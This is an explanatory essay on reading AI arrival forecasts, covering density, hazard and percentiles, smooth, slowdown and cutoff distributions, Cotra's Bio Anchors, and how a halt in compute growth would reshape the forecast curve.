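# Smooth and cutoff distributions in AI timeline forecasts

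## What does a forecast curve for AI arrival say?

An AI timeline forecast is an estimate of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of capability. The level that matters most for planning is transformative AI, meaning AI capable enough to change civilisation, for example by doubling the rate of technological progress. Because nobody knows the date, careful forecasters spread their probability over many possible dates, which produces a curve.

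The shape of the curve depends on what the forecaster thinks drives progress. AI companies have been training their systems with more computing power ("compute") every year, but they may run out of money to keep increasing it. A forecaster who expects progress to continue even if compute stops growing will draw a smooth curve with a long tail. One who thinks progress depends heavily on compute will draw a curve that falls steeply at the point where that growth stops. These two forecasters can agree on the chance that AI arrives in the next five years and still have very different median arrival dates.

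### Density, percentiles and hazard

Forecasters usually plot a probability density curve. The area under the curve between two dates is the probability that AI arrives between them. If the curve is at 6% a year throughout 2030 and 2031, the chance of arrival in those two years is 12%.

The cumulative probability is the chance that AI has arrived by a given date, which is the area under the curve to the left of that date. It can rise or stay flat but never fall. If it is 50% at the start of 2030 and another 10% of the total probability lies within that year, it is 60% at the end of the year.

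A percentile is the date by which the cumulative probability reaches a given level, such as 10% for the 10th percentile or 50% for the median. The 80% interval runs from the 10th percentile to the 90th. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, publishes its forecasts in this form. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives each author's percentiles for an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo and Lifland nearly agree on how soon this could happen, with 10th percentiles of January 2027 and June 2027 respectively. Their 90th percentiles, April 2030 and October 2070, are about forty years apart.

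The hazard is the chance of arrival per year, given that it has not happened yet:

hazard = density ÷ (1 − cumulative probability)

If 10% of the probability lies in 2030 and 50% lies before it, 50% remains at the start of 2030, so the hazard for that year is 10 ÷ 50, or 20%. A falling hazard might be a sign that a forecaster expects progress to slow, but a falling density is not, because the density eventually falls in every forecast. For example, a constant hazard of 10% a year gives a density of 10% in the first year, 9% in the second and 8.1% in the third, because less probability remains each year.

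The last quantity is the no-arrival share, the probability that the milestone is never reached, or not reached within the period the forecaster models. If the cumulative curve flattens out at 80%, the no-arrival share is 20%. If the share is above 50%, the forecast has no median arrival date. On a chart that ends in 2050, "never" and "in 2060" look the same, so it helps to check whether the forecaster means "never" or only "not by 2050".

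### Reading Kokotajlo's curve of early 2026

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had a public forecast curve in early 2026 for when AI would be "at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks". The philosopher Toby Ord examines it in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026). The curve peaks in 2028, but only 27% of the probability lies at or before the peak. The median is 2030, and the 80% interval runs from 2027 to some date after 2050.

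The peak and the median differ because the curve is right-skewed. Its left side is short because arrival can't happen before today, while its right side has no limit. The peak (or mode) is the single most likely year. The median divides the area under the curve in half, and it comes later than the peak because so much of the area lies to the right. The mean comes later still because it takes into account how far away each year is, so even a small chance of very late arrival raises it a lot.

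A textbook case is the lognormal curve, a bell curve in the logarithm of the waiting time. Its peak, median and mean are

e^(μ − σ²), e^μ and e^(μ + σ²/2),

where μ is the average of the logarithm and σ is its spread. With a median wait of 10 years and σ = 1, the peak comes after 3.7 years and the mean after 16.5. Only 16% of the probability lies before the peak.

The mean is rarely worth quoting for AI arrival, as Kokotajlo's curve illustrates. Ord splits the curve by US presidential term: 28% in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after, and 24% over all later terms. With each of the first three shares placed in the middle of its term, the mean is about 2035 if the late 24% averages 2050, and about 2042 if it averages 2080. The median is 2030 in both cases. If any of that 24% is the probability that AI never arrives, there is no finite mean.

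Mixing up the peak and the median misleads readers. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, AI Futures Project complains that after Kokotajlo and his colleagues released a new model, several newspapers compared the old peak year of 2027 with the new model's central estimate. This comparison made the change look larger than it was. Kokotajlo's median for human-level AI had moved from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026.

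The shares by term also give the hazard. The last two columns below are arithmetic from Ord's figures.

| Period | Share of the probability | Not yet arrived at the start | Hazard over the period | Average hazard per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 to January 2029 | 28% | 100% | 28% | about 11% |
| January 2029 to January 2033 | 35% | 72% | 49% | about 15% |
| January 2033 to January 2037 | 13% | 37% | 35% | about 10% |

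Between the second row and the third, the share of the probability drops by nearly two thirds, while the hazard over the term drops by little more than a quarter. Most of the steep drop on the density chart occurs because less probability remains for later dates. But the hazard also falls, and it keeps falling after 2037. Of the 24% that remains then, Kokotajlo leaves 10 percentage points for dates more than 25 years off, which implies a hazard of roughly 6% a year from 2037 to the early 2050s.

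A forecast can have a falling hazard for two reasons, and the chart doesn't show which one applies. The forecaster may expect progress to slow in the 2030s because money or compute stops growing. Or the forecaster may expect steady progress but be uncertain how hard the problem is. In that case, the hazard falls because a world that reaches 2037 without expert-level AI is probably one in which the problem was harder than it looked.

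As a forecast, this curve is already out of date. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, including Kokotajlo, put the probability of reaching the same milestone before 2028 at 35 to 65%. Their main reason was that METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimated that AI was already speeding up progress at Anthropic.

### What the forecasters extrapolate

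To predict a date, a forecaster needs a measure of progress to extrapolate. One common choice is effective compute, which Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines as training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency from better software. If better software lets a company reach last year's capability with a third of the compute, each unit of training compute now counts as three units of effective compute.

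Effective compute has two sources of growth, more compute and more efficient software. If a company trains with four times as much compute as a year ago and its software is three times as efficient, its effective compute has grown twelvefold. Forecasters mostly count in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) so that they can add instead of multiply. In this example, compute contributes 0.60 orders of magnitude and software 0.48, for a total of 1.08 in the year. If compute stopped growing, effective compute would grow by at most the 0.48 from software, and whether software would keep improving even that fast is one of the main disputes in this field.

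The second source is usually called algorithmic progress, meaning growth in what a fixed amount of compute can achieve. Epoch AI's essay calls this a bit of a misnomer, since much of the gain may come from better training data. Its best guess is a factor of ten a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. That guess is hard to reconcile with *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, which uses a factor of about ten a year for effective compute as a whole. If software alone supplied that factor, there would be no room for growth in compute.

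*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* concedes another weakness of effective compute. "The same capability with less compute" is undefined until someone picks a test of capability, and different tests can give different answers.

The other measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. An AI with an 80% time horizon of one hour succeeds at 80% of tasks that take a skilled person an hour. METR publishes such measurements for coding tasks. Forecasters guess what horizon a milestone requires, then extend the trend in these measurements until it reaches that horizon. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo cut the 80% horizon he required for an Automated Coder from three years to one because a new model had impressed him. This change and a faster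 measured trend helped move his median from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August, the same forecasters doubted whether any finite horizon corresponds to the milestone.

### Smooth, slowdown and cutoff

To compare the three shapes, suppose that each has a hazard of 10% a year from 2027 to 2031. The cumulative probability then reaches 41% at the end of 2031 in all three cases.

A smooth distribution is a density with no sudden change at any date. In the example, the hazard stays at 10%. The density falls from 6.6% in 2031 to 5.9% in 2032, the median is in 2033, and the cumulative probability reaches 92% by the end of 2050. Published smooth curves tend instead to rise to a peak and then decline over decades. Ord finds that rough shape in the forecasts of people who disagree strongly about the median.

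A slowdown distribution drops abruptly to a lower level when an input stops growing, then continues from there. If the hazard falls to 2% a year in 2032, the density drops from 6.6% to 1.2% in one year, the median moves out to 2040, and the cumulative probability at the end of 2050 is only 60%. Some people with early dates support the reasoning behind this shape. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, expect growth in training compute and human research labour to slow, and therefore expect slower progress, not counting any help from AI-run research. They don't claim that the change will happen overnight, as a truly abrupt drop in the curve would require.

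In a cutoff distribution, the density drops to zero when progress stops. If the hazard is zero from 2032, the cumulative probability stays at 41%, so the probability of no arrival is 59% and the distribution has no median. Few people would defend this forecast literally, since it requires progress to end completely and permanently, but it marks the far end of the range.

Forecasters who are unsure which case they are in can use a mixture, which is a weighted average of several distributions. Weighting the three above equally gives a 64% chance that AI arrives by the end of 2050. If the stop might come in 2029, 2031 or 2034, the curve for each date drops suddenly, but the average of many such curves slopes down gently. So a smooth curve on a published chart doesn't prove that its author expects smooth progress.

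### Which event, and on what condition?

Two curves are comparable only if they describe the same event. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), the blogger thezvi lists half a dozen things that people mean by "timelines", including the first system with some particular capability, the moment when AI takes over AI research, and the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. These could happen years apart. Even one team's forecasts from the same day differ by milestone. In November 2026, Lifland and his colleagues all thought that a "Superhuman AI Researcher", which could replace a company's entire human research staff, would probably arrive in 2027. They gave probabilities of only 35 to 65% that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

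A conditional forecast applies only if a stated assumption is true, while an unconditional one also covers the cases where the assumption is false. To convert the first into the second, the forecaster weights the forecast for each case by the probability of that case. Suppose someone gives AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028 if nobody deliberately slows it down and a 10% chance if somebody does, and thinks a deliberate slowdown is 30% likely. Their unconditional forecast is 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 10% = 38%. Two forecasters who publish 50% with this condition and 38% without it may therefore agree about everything.

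Forecasters haven't always been clear about whether their forecasts allow for political and other non-technical delays. Until August 2026 the AI Futures Project's supplementary notes implied that its forecasts did, while some of its members were leaving such delays out. Since then its forecasts have been conditional on development going "as fast as is technically feasible". Kokotajlo's early-2026 curve predates the clarification, so some of the difference between it and his later forecasts may come from the change in what was being forecast. The AI Futures Project thinks a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 is likely, while thezvi puts it at somewhat under 50%. This looks more like a real disagreement, because both seem to be describing a world without a substantial deliberate slowdown. The Project assumes no such slowdown, and thezvi adds that collective action to slow AI would lengthen the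 timelines he discusses.

A forecast made under the "as fast as is technically feasible" assumption can also have a slowdown shape, because the assumption doesn't require every input to keep growing. It rules out government intervention to slow AI, but the Project's model can still include slower growth in data centres.

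## How does uncertainty about algorithmic progress produce a smooth curve?

A forecaster who works with effective compute estimates how much more of it is needed to reach the milestone and how fast it will grow, then divides the first estimate by the second to get a waiting time. Both estimates are uncertain, so the result is a spread of dates, which is smooth as long as nothing in the calculation changes suddenly. Algorithmic progress is only a minor source of the uncertainty in the example below, because the amount of effective compute still needed is much harder to estimate.

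### From distance to date

Let X be the distance to the milestone, in orders of magnitude of effective compute above today's level. Nobody knows X, so the forecaster gives it a density f. Let x(t) be the distance that AI developers will have covered t years from now. They reach the milestone by year t if X is no greater than x(t), so

probability of arrival by year t = F(x(t)),

where F is the cumulative probability for X. The density over dates is the rate at which this probability grows with t. By the chain rule of calculus, that is

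density at year t = f(x(t)) × x′(t),

where x′(t) is the speed of progress in orders of magnitude a year.

Suppose f is 10% per order of magnitude at the level AI has reached in some future year. If effective compute is then growing by one order of magnitude a year, the density over dates is 10% a year. At half that growth rate, it is 5% a year. Likewise, the hazard per year is the hazard per order of magnitude multiplied by the growth rate in orders of magnitude per year.

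The curve over dates therefore has no jumps if f has none and the speed never changes abruptly. The formula is a simplification because it treats the milestone as a fixed amount of effective compute and leaves out any delay between that amount becoming available and someone building the AI. A fixed one-year delay would shift the whole curve a year later without changing its shape.

### An invented example

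Let X follow a lognormal distribution with a median of 5 orders of magnitude and a spread of 0.8 in its natural logarithm. Let compute grow by 0.6 orders of magnitude a year and algorithmic efficiency by 0.4, for a total of one. These numbers are invented, but the 0.4 is not far from the three estimates collected in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, which work out to 0.45 to 0.6.

Because the total speed is one order of magnitude per year, the distance in orders of magnitude equals the wait in years. The 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of the wait are 1.8, 5 and 13.9 years. The probability density peaks at about 14% a year after 2.6 years, then falls to 10% at year 5, 3.4% at year 10 and 0.6% at year 20. The curve rises quickly and falls slowly, like those in published forecasts, and producing it required no assumptions about funding crises or breakthroughs.

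Now suppose the forecaster doesn't know how fast algorithms will improve and gives equal weight to rates of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 orders of magnitude a year.

| Algorithmic progress per year | Total speed | Median wait | Chance of arrival by year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 6.3 years | 39% |
| 0.4 | 1.0 | 5.0 years | 50% |
| 0.8 | 1.4 | 3.6 years | 66% |
| Equal weight on all three | | 4.8 years | 52% |

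The fastest rate is four times the slowest, yet the chance of arrival by year 5 rises only from 50% to 52%. The 10th and 90th percentiles also hardly change, becoming 1.7 and 14.0 years.

This is partly because the fast and slow cases shift the forecast in opposite directions, and partly because algorithms supply less than half of the growth, so a fourfold range in algorithmic progress becomes a less than twofold range in total speed. The remaining uncertainty about speed is small compared with the uncertainty about X. The waiting time is X divided by the speed, so its logarithm is the logarithm of X minus the logarithm of the speed. Independent spreads combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so spreads of 0.8 for the logarithm of X and 0.23 for the logarithm of the speed give √(0.8² + 0.23²) ≈ 0.83 for the logarithm of the waiting time.

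If forecasters knew that the distance was exactly 5 orders of magnitude and were uncertain only about algorithmic progress, the three rates would give possible dates 3.6, 5 and 6.3 years away. A continuous range of rates would fill the gaps between them and produce a smooth curve. But the curve would have no long tail, because compute alone would cover the distance in 8.3 years even if algorithms stopped improving today. While compute keeps growing at this pace, any probability of a later date has to come from uncertainty about the distance.

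Some doubts about algorithms, however, are doubts about distance. A forecaster may think that present methods can't reach the milestone at any affordable scale and that someone must first invent better ones. That doubt belongs in f, as extra probability that the distance is very large, rather than in a slightly lower yearly rate.

### What the choice of curve assumes about late dates

The table compares the lognormal curve for X with two alternatives that have the same median and nearly the same 10th percentile. Effective compute still grows by one order of magnitude a year.

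| Curve for X | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Chance of a wait over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 2.5 | 1.8 years | 5 years | 8.2 years | about 1 in a billion |
| Gamma, shape 2.5 | 1.9 years | 5 years | 10.6 years | 0.4% |
| Lognormal, log-spread 0.8 | 1.8 years | 5 years | 13.9 years | 4.2% |

These forecasts are nearly identical over the next five years. At twenty years, the lognormal gives about eleven times as much remaining probability as the gamma, and the normal gives almost none.

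A normal curve (the ordinary bell curve) is a natural choice if the compute requirement is the product of many separate factors. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and a sum of many independent errors tends towards a bell shape. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, an essay on forecasting methods, gives an example in which five guesses are each off by a factor of two. Because some of the errors cancel, the combined estimate is off by a factor of only about 4.6, or two thirds of an order of magnitude. The calculation fails if even one guess is far off. The normal curve in the table also puts 2% of its probability on distances below zero, which the table leaves out.

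The gamma curve describes the total wait for several steps that happen one after another, each taking a random amount of progress. With the numbers above, its hazard rises from 24% a year at year 5 to 37% at year 20 and levels off at 44%. So a forecaster who chooses this curve thinks the next order of magnitude still has a good chance of being enough, however many have already fallen short.

With the lognormal curve, the hazard peaks at about 20% a year around year 5, falls to 18% at year 10 and 13% at year 20, and keeps falling towards zero. This curve suits a forecaster who thinks their estimate of the distance to AI could be off by some factor, and who would take a long wait as evidence that most of that distance remains. Forecasters can't use data on AI arrival to choose between these curves, since it hasn't happened yet, so they have to judge how surprising a very long wait would be.

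In all three cases the cumulative probability approaches 100% if effective compute grows forever. A forecaster who thinks the milestone may be impossible has to separately include a probability that it never arrives.

### Bio Anchors, a forecast built this way

The landmark forecast of this type is *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), or Bio Anchors, a draft report by Ajeya Cotra, who was a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Its central idea, according to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, is that if compute is the main bottleneck, a forecaster can replace the vague question of when AI will arrive with one about a measurable quantity. In Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky called Bio Anchors the forecast he found most informative, with some caveats.

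Scott Alexander described Cotra's method in *Biological Anchors*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. Cotra estimated how much computation the human brain does, then how much it would take to train a neural network that does the same amount. She lowered this training requirement each year to account for better algorithms, and worked out when developers could afford the reduced amount. Computation is measured in FLOPs, each a single arithmetic operation. Training GPT-3, the most advanced AI of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOPs.

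Since nobody knew whether the brain was the right comparison, Cotra used several comparisons, which she called anchors. One was the computation done by all animals' nervous systems over evolution. Others assumed different lengths for the tasks the AI would have to learn, from seconds to years. She spread 90% of the weight over the anchors and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were too low. In the notation used here, f is the weighted average of the anchors, and the forecasts of spending, chip prices and algorithms make up x(t).

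According to the archive entry *Ajeya Cotra*, the result was a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. Those dates are 11 and 32 years after 2020, and the ratio of these waits is close to the ratio of the 10th percentile to the median in the invented example.

By 2026 the median looked much too late. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander revisited the report and placed the range of current opinion between the late 2020s and the 2040s. Cotra had already moved her median to 2040 in 2022. Alexander thinks she was nearly right about spending and the price of compute, but wrong about algorithms. She assumed that algorithms would become 30% more efficient each year, but later data showed annual gains of about 200%, a tripling.

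Cotra's main source was a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown, which measured how much compute later systems needed to match an image-recognition result from 2012. The requirement halved about every 16 months, which is a 68% gain in efficiency a year. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers could optimise directly for a well-defined image test but can't do so for a system that nobody has built. In orders of magnitude a year, the study's estimate was 0.23, Cotra used 0.11 and the later figure is 0.48. About two thirds of the gap between Cotra's figure and the later one therefore came from the study, and a third from her adjustment. She also wrote that she had spent less time on this input than on any other main one.

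Alexander draws on the 2025 report card *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, which supports a more complicated diagnosis. It updates Tom Davidson's 2023 model, which extended Cotra's approach by letting AI speed up its own development and originally predicted full automation of the economy around 2040. The report card raises the growth of effective compute from 2.5-fold to about 12-fold a year and lowers the amount required for full automation from 10³⁶ FLOP to 2 × 10³² FLOP. It puts the best AI systems of late 2024 at about 10²⁷ FLOP. The third column below divides the remaining orders of magnitude by the number gained each year, and the last column gives the dates the model predicts.

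| Required effective compute | Growth per year | Wait from late 2024 by simple division | Date in Davidson's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10³⁶ FLOP | 2.5-fold | 23 years | 2040 |
| 10³⁶ FLOP | 12-fold | 8 years | late 2034 |
| 2 × 10³² FLOP | 2.5-fold | 13 years | 2032 |
| 2 × 10³² FLOP | 12-fold | 5 years | late 2028 |

The last two columns don't match exactly because the model includes AI's help with research and limits on the share of chips that go into training, but the pattern is the same. Alexander writes that putting the measured growth rates into Davidson's model gives a date of 2030. In the report card, those rates only bring the date to late 2034, and the rest of the change comes from a shorter distance.

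Training compute, like algorithms, grew faster than Davidson assumed. His original settings imply that compute would roughly double each year and that algorithms would improve about 1.2-fold. The report card gives annual growth of four- to five-fold for compute and three-fold for algorithms. Both of his figures were too low by a factor of a little over two, so in his model compute and algorithms contribute about equally to the error.

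The shorter distance is the weaker of the two changes, as the report card acknowledges. It depends on a guess that 2024 AI systems could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, and on Davidson's estimate that going from 1% to 100% takes six orders of magnitude. If those systems could automate only 1% and the gap is eight orders of magnitude, the requirement rises back to 10³⁵.

*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* offers another explanation for the miss. Companies found that AI gives better answers when it uses more compute on each one (test-time compute). GPT-5 probably used less than ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, while earlier generations had each used about a hundred times as much as the one before. So some of the recent progress came from a source that Cotra's model didn't track. Alexander considers this too small to matter in a forecast that spans a dozen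 orders of magnitude. A reader of the essay replied that test-time compute gave a one-off gain worth about two years and soon costs more than hiring people. If that is right, test-time compute moved the forecast but didn't permanently change the speed of progress.

In the comments on Astral Codex Ten, one reader doubted that correcting the algorithmic estimate alone would have fixed Cotra's forecast. The reader suspected that social pressure had favoured a respectable-sounding date, and that Cotra would have adjusted something else if her estimate had been higher. The reader pointed out that her 2022 revision made about five changes that brought the date closer, none of which was simply a faster rate of algorithmic progress. Alexander answered that only one suitable study existed in 2020, which left her little freedom. That is a fair defence of the 68% figure, but she lowered it to 30% on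 her own judgement.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, Alexander described a problem that David Schneider-Joseph found with Cotra's estimate that the algorithms of 2020 were about 2.5 orders of magnitude behind the brain. Cotra based the estimate partly on comparisons of other machines with their biological counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys. Most of these comparisons would have given a similar answer in 2000 or 2040, so the estimate would barely have changed, even though the remaining distance should shrink as the field advances.

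Alexander argues that the extreme anchors made little difference, because the highest and lowest cancel out and the most plausible anchor alone gives nearly the same result. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* replies that averaging doesn't help if the method for producing the estimates is unsound. Nematode worms account for over 90% of the computation in the evolution anchor, which the essay takes as a sign of an unsound method.

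Even if Alexander is right about the median, his defence doesn't extend to the shape of the distribution. In an invented example, the central anchor puts the distance at 5 orders of magnitude with a standard deviation of 1, so its 10th and 90th percentiles are 3.7 and 6.3. Suppose 20% of the weight then goes to an anchor centred on 1 and another 20% to one centred on 12, each with the same standard deviation. Because these two anchors have equal weight on opposite sides of the central one, the median stays at 5, but the 10th and 90th percentiles move to 1 and 12.

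### Does disagreement among experts justify a broad curve?

Bio Anchors gets its breadth from competing hypotheses inside a single model. Toby Ord, in his essay for Forethought, bases the case for a broad distribution on disagreement among well-informed experts, who have disagreed about AI timelines for years despite a great deal of new evidence. Anyone who gives a narrow range has to believe that the experts whose forecasts fall outside it are almost certainly wrong. Ord thinks this is unreasonable, because in a dispute between equally capable people the other side is right about half the time. The experts also come from different fields, and no one person can judge all of their evidence.

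The gap he means is wide. In early 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive by 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly would by 2030. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, gave a median forecast of 2045 for the full automation of remote work.

Ord also argues that many of the experts have broad forecasts themselves. In 2023 Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil each drew a curve for the year when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but the curves overlapped a lot. Ord suggests that a mixture of the three would be a decent forecast. He cites Epoch AI's collection of estimates from the same year, in which every 80% interval was at least 50 years wide.

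Some of this spread arises because the forecasts are for different milestones, such as Amodei's geniuses and Erdil's remote workers. Combining them produces a distribution that is too broad as a forecast of any one milestone. In the 2023 comparison, all three forecasters answered the same question and still disagreed widely.

The economist David Roodman raised a more technical objection, to Cotra's "ecumenical" averaging of the anchors. *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors* gives the standard Bayesian alternative. If two normal curves are independent evidence about the same quantity, the Bayesian method weights each mean by its precision, and the combined curve is narrower than either. Suppose one expert puts the distance at 4 orders of magnitude and another at 8, both with a standard deviation of 2. The average of their curves has a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 2.8, while the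 Bayesian combination has the same mean but a standard deviation of only 1.4.

For AI timelines, averaging is better than the Bayesian rule, which suits two instruments that measure the same thing with unrelated errors. AI forecasters study the same trends and read each other's work, so multiplying their curves would count much of the evidence twice. They also disagree about which model of progress is correct. If one forecaster is right and the other is wrong, we have no reason to be confident in a date halfway between their dates. Ord's conclusion holds up here if the experts are about equally credible.

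Ord's own forecast is for AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong, and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, 12 years away, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away. That interval is wider than a lognormal curve with the same 10th percentile and median would give. On a lognormal curve, the ratio of the 90th percentile to the median equals the ratio of the median to the 10th percentile. Ord's median wait is four times his 10th percentile, so a lognormal curve would put the 90th percentile at 48 years instead of 100. Kokotajlo's early-2026 curve also has a longer upper tail than a lognormal curve. His 10th percentile and median are about 1 and 4 years away, so a lognormal 90th percentile would be about 16 years, and his is about 25.

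As with a falling hazard rate, the percentiles don't show whether this extra probability of late arrival comes from uncertainty about the distance or from an expected slowdown.

### Can a broad curve have a sudden drop?

Ord recommends that everyone have a curve of roughly the same shape as his, with one peak and a long decline. His argument from disagreement supports a wide curve, but a wide curve need not be smooth. The curve in the example with three anchors is wide, with an 80% interval from 1 to 12 orders of magnitude, but it has almost no probability between 8 and 9.

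A broad curve can also fall abruptly. The slowdown distribution described earlier, whose annual hazard drops from 10% to 2% after five years, has an 80% interval from 1 to 93 years. With a steady annual hazard of 10%, the interval is 1 to 22 years. The drop makes the forecast much broader because it moves a large share of the probability into the distant future.

Averaging over experts often smooths the result because their curves peak in different years. Whether it removes a drop depends on what the experts disagree about. Suppose three experts give densities of 8%, 5% and 2% for the same year, and all three expect progress to slow by 60% the year after. Their average falls from 5% to 2%, as steeply as each individual curve. Disagreement about how far away the milestone is, however large, doesn't smooth out a slowdown that they all expect at the same time.

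## What happens to the curve if compute growth stops?

Training compute is the input whose growth forecasters most often expect to end. In an essay for Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel summed up his forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do the intellectual work people do) as "this decade or bust". He immediately added that he expects the probability per year to be lower after 2030, but not zero.

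Patel argues that the yearly probability of AGI "craters" after 2030 because training compute can't keep growing at its current rate. The compute used to train the best AI systems has grown more than fourfold a year over the past decade, and he thinks chips, electricity or the share of the whole economy that training would consume will prevent this from continuing beyond 2030. Progress will then have to come mostly from better algorithms, but he expects researchers to be running out of easy improvements there too, at least within deep learning.

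Patel's dates weren't especially early. In June 2025 he would have taken an even bet on 2028 for AI that can handle a small business's taxes from start to finish, and on 2032 for AI that learns on the job as well as a person does in any white-collar role. A median of 2032 is compatible with his expectation that the chances will fall sharply after 2030, if the chances before then are fairly high. Suppose the hazard for on-the-job learning is constant until the end of 2030 and then drops by 60% (an invented figure). For the total probability to reach 50% by the end of 2032, the hazard before the drop has to be about 11% a year. That puts 45% of the probability before 2031, 5% in 2031 and 2032, and 35% after 2040. This fits Patel's remark that if his longer dates are right, the world could look fairly normal into the 2030s or even the 2040s.

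In a comment on the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, Kokotajlo wrote that he thinks about the subject in basically the same way. But he gave on-the-job learning a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, because he expected AI programmers to speed up algorithmic research.

### Counting orders of magnitude instead of years

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had used the slogan a year earlier, in a June 2024 addendum to *From GPT-4 to AGI*, part of Situational Awareness. He wrote that he used to distrust forecasts that put a lot of probability on the current decade, because they seemed to treat it as special. He thought uncertainty about what AGI requires should spread the forecast over a much longer period. He changed his mind when he applied that uncertainty to orders of magnitude of effective compute instead of to years. By his estimate, developers will gain about five orders of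 magnitude in four years and more than ten over the decade. Moore's law, the long-running trend of improvement in computer chips, produced 1 to 1.5 per decade at its best.

The formula from the previous section, density = f(x) × speed, can be applied to whole decades. If a forecaster puts 4% on each order of magnitude, a decade that covers ten of them gets 40% of the probability. If the next decade moves at a quarter of the speed, it covers 2.5 orders of magnitude and gets 10%.

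Aschenbrenner expects a "slow slog" after the early 2030s because much of the present growth comes from gains that can happen only once. Developers used to think a million dollars was a lot to spend on a model, and by the end of the decade they may have computing clusters worth $100 billion to $1 trillion. He thinks spending can grow little faster than the economy after that. AI chips have improved faster than Moore's law because designers have been specialising them for AI, and little of that work will remain by 2030. He is least sure about algorithms, but he expects them to improve more slowly once most suitably talented people already work on AI.

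Aschenbrenner concludes that people can reasonably disagree about the median, but that the single most likely year should "certainly" fall late this decade or so. That is too strong, because the most likely year depends on f, the forecaster's distribution over the distance to AGI. For example, a forecaster might think the distance is about 16 orders of magnitude, with a standard deviation of 3. If developers cover ten orders of magnitude at one a year and then slow to a quarter of one a year, this forecaster's density is 1.8% a year just before the slowdown and falls to 0.5% just after it. It then climbs for 24 years to a peak of 3.3% a year. Aschenbrenner's claim holds for people who are very unsure of the distance or think it is short, but not for someone who is fairly confident that AGI lies well beyond what developers can reach this decade.

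In 2025, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, made the fuller case for a slowdown. He argued that neither investment nor the research workforce can keep growing at current rates much beyond 2030. AI companies could afford a $10 billion training run in 2028, but another tenfold increase in scale would require hundreds of billions of dollars, and the one after that would require trillions. If companies kept buying AI chips at the same rate, the chips would use more than 4% of US electricity by 2028, so ten times as many would need about 40%. Each discovery in algorithmic research also makes the next one harder, so a steady pace requires an ever larger workforce. Todd added that slower growth in compute would slow this research too, by leaving researchers less compute for experiments.

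Todd didn't expect progress to halt. He gave about even odds to two rough scenarios, one in which AI has transformative effects by about 2030 and one in which progress slows, though he said his number could range from 30% to 80% depending on the day. To show how much a slowdown would matter, he calculated that a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take over 14 years instead of 2.5 if compute and algorithmic efficiency each grew by 50% a year instead of threefold. At those rates, however, effective compute would grow 2.25-fold a year and the jump would take about 7 years, which is still almost three times as long. It would take 14 years only if effective compute as a whole grew by about 50% a year.

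Compute growth hadn't slowed by mid-2026. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin reported in July that the world's available compute was still tripling every year. He also cited the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines AI scores on about 40 tests and had been rising two to three times faster since September 2024 than before. He said people had kept predicting that AI progress was about to stall, and it never did. Patel and Todd both expected growth to continue for several more years, so this isn't evidence against them. But their forecasts of what happens afterwards rest on a model of progress, because the slowdown hasn't happened yet.

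### Stopping compute in year 4

The invented example from the previous section shows what such a model implies. The distance to the milestone has a lognormal distribution with a median of 5 orders of magnitude, compute contributes 0.6 orders of magnitude a year, and algorithms contribute 0.4. Now let compute stop growing after four years while algorithms continue at the same rate. The distance covered by year t is

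x(t) = t until year 4, and x(t) = 4 + 0.4 × (t − 4) after that.

The forecast is unchanged until compute growth stops in year 4, by which time the chance of arrival is 39% and f is 12.0% per order of magnitude. When growth stops, developers go from covering one order of magnitude a year to covering 0.4, so the density falls from 12.0% to 4.8% a year. The hazard falls by the same proportion, from 20% to 8% a year, because the remaining probability doesn't change at that moment.

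After year 4, progress that would otherwise have taken one year takes two and a half. The median therefore moves from 5 years to 6.5, and the 90th percentile from 13.9 to about 29. The 10th percentile stays at 1.8 years.

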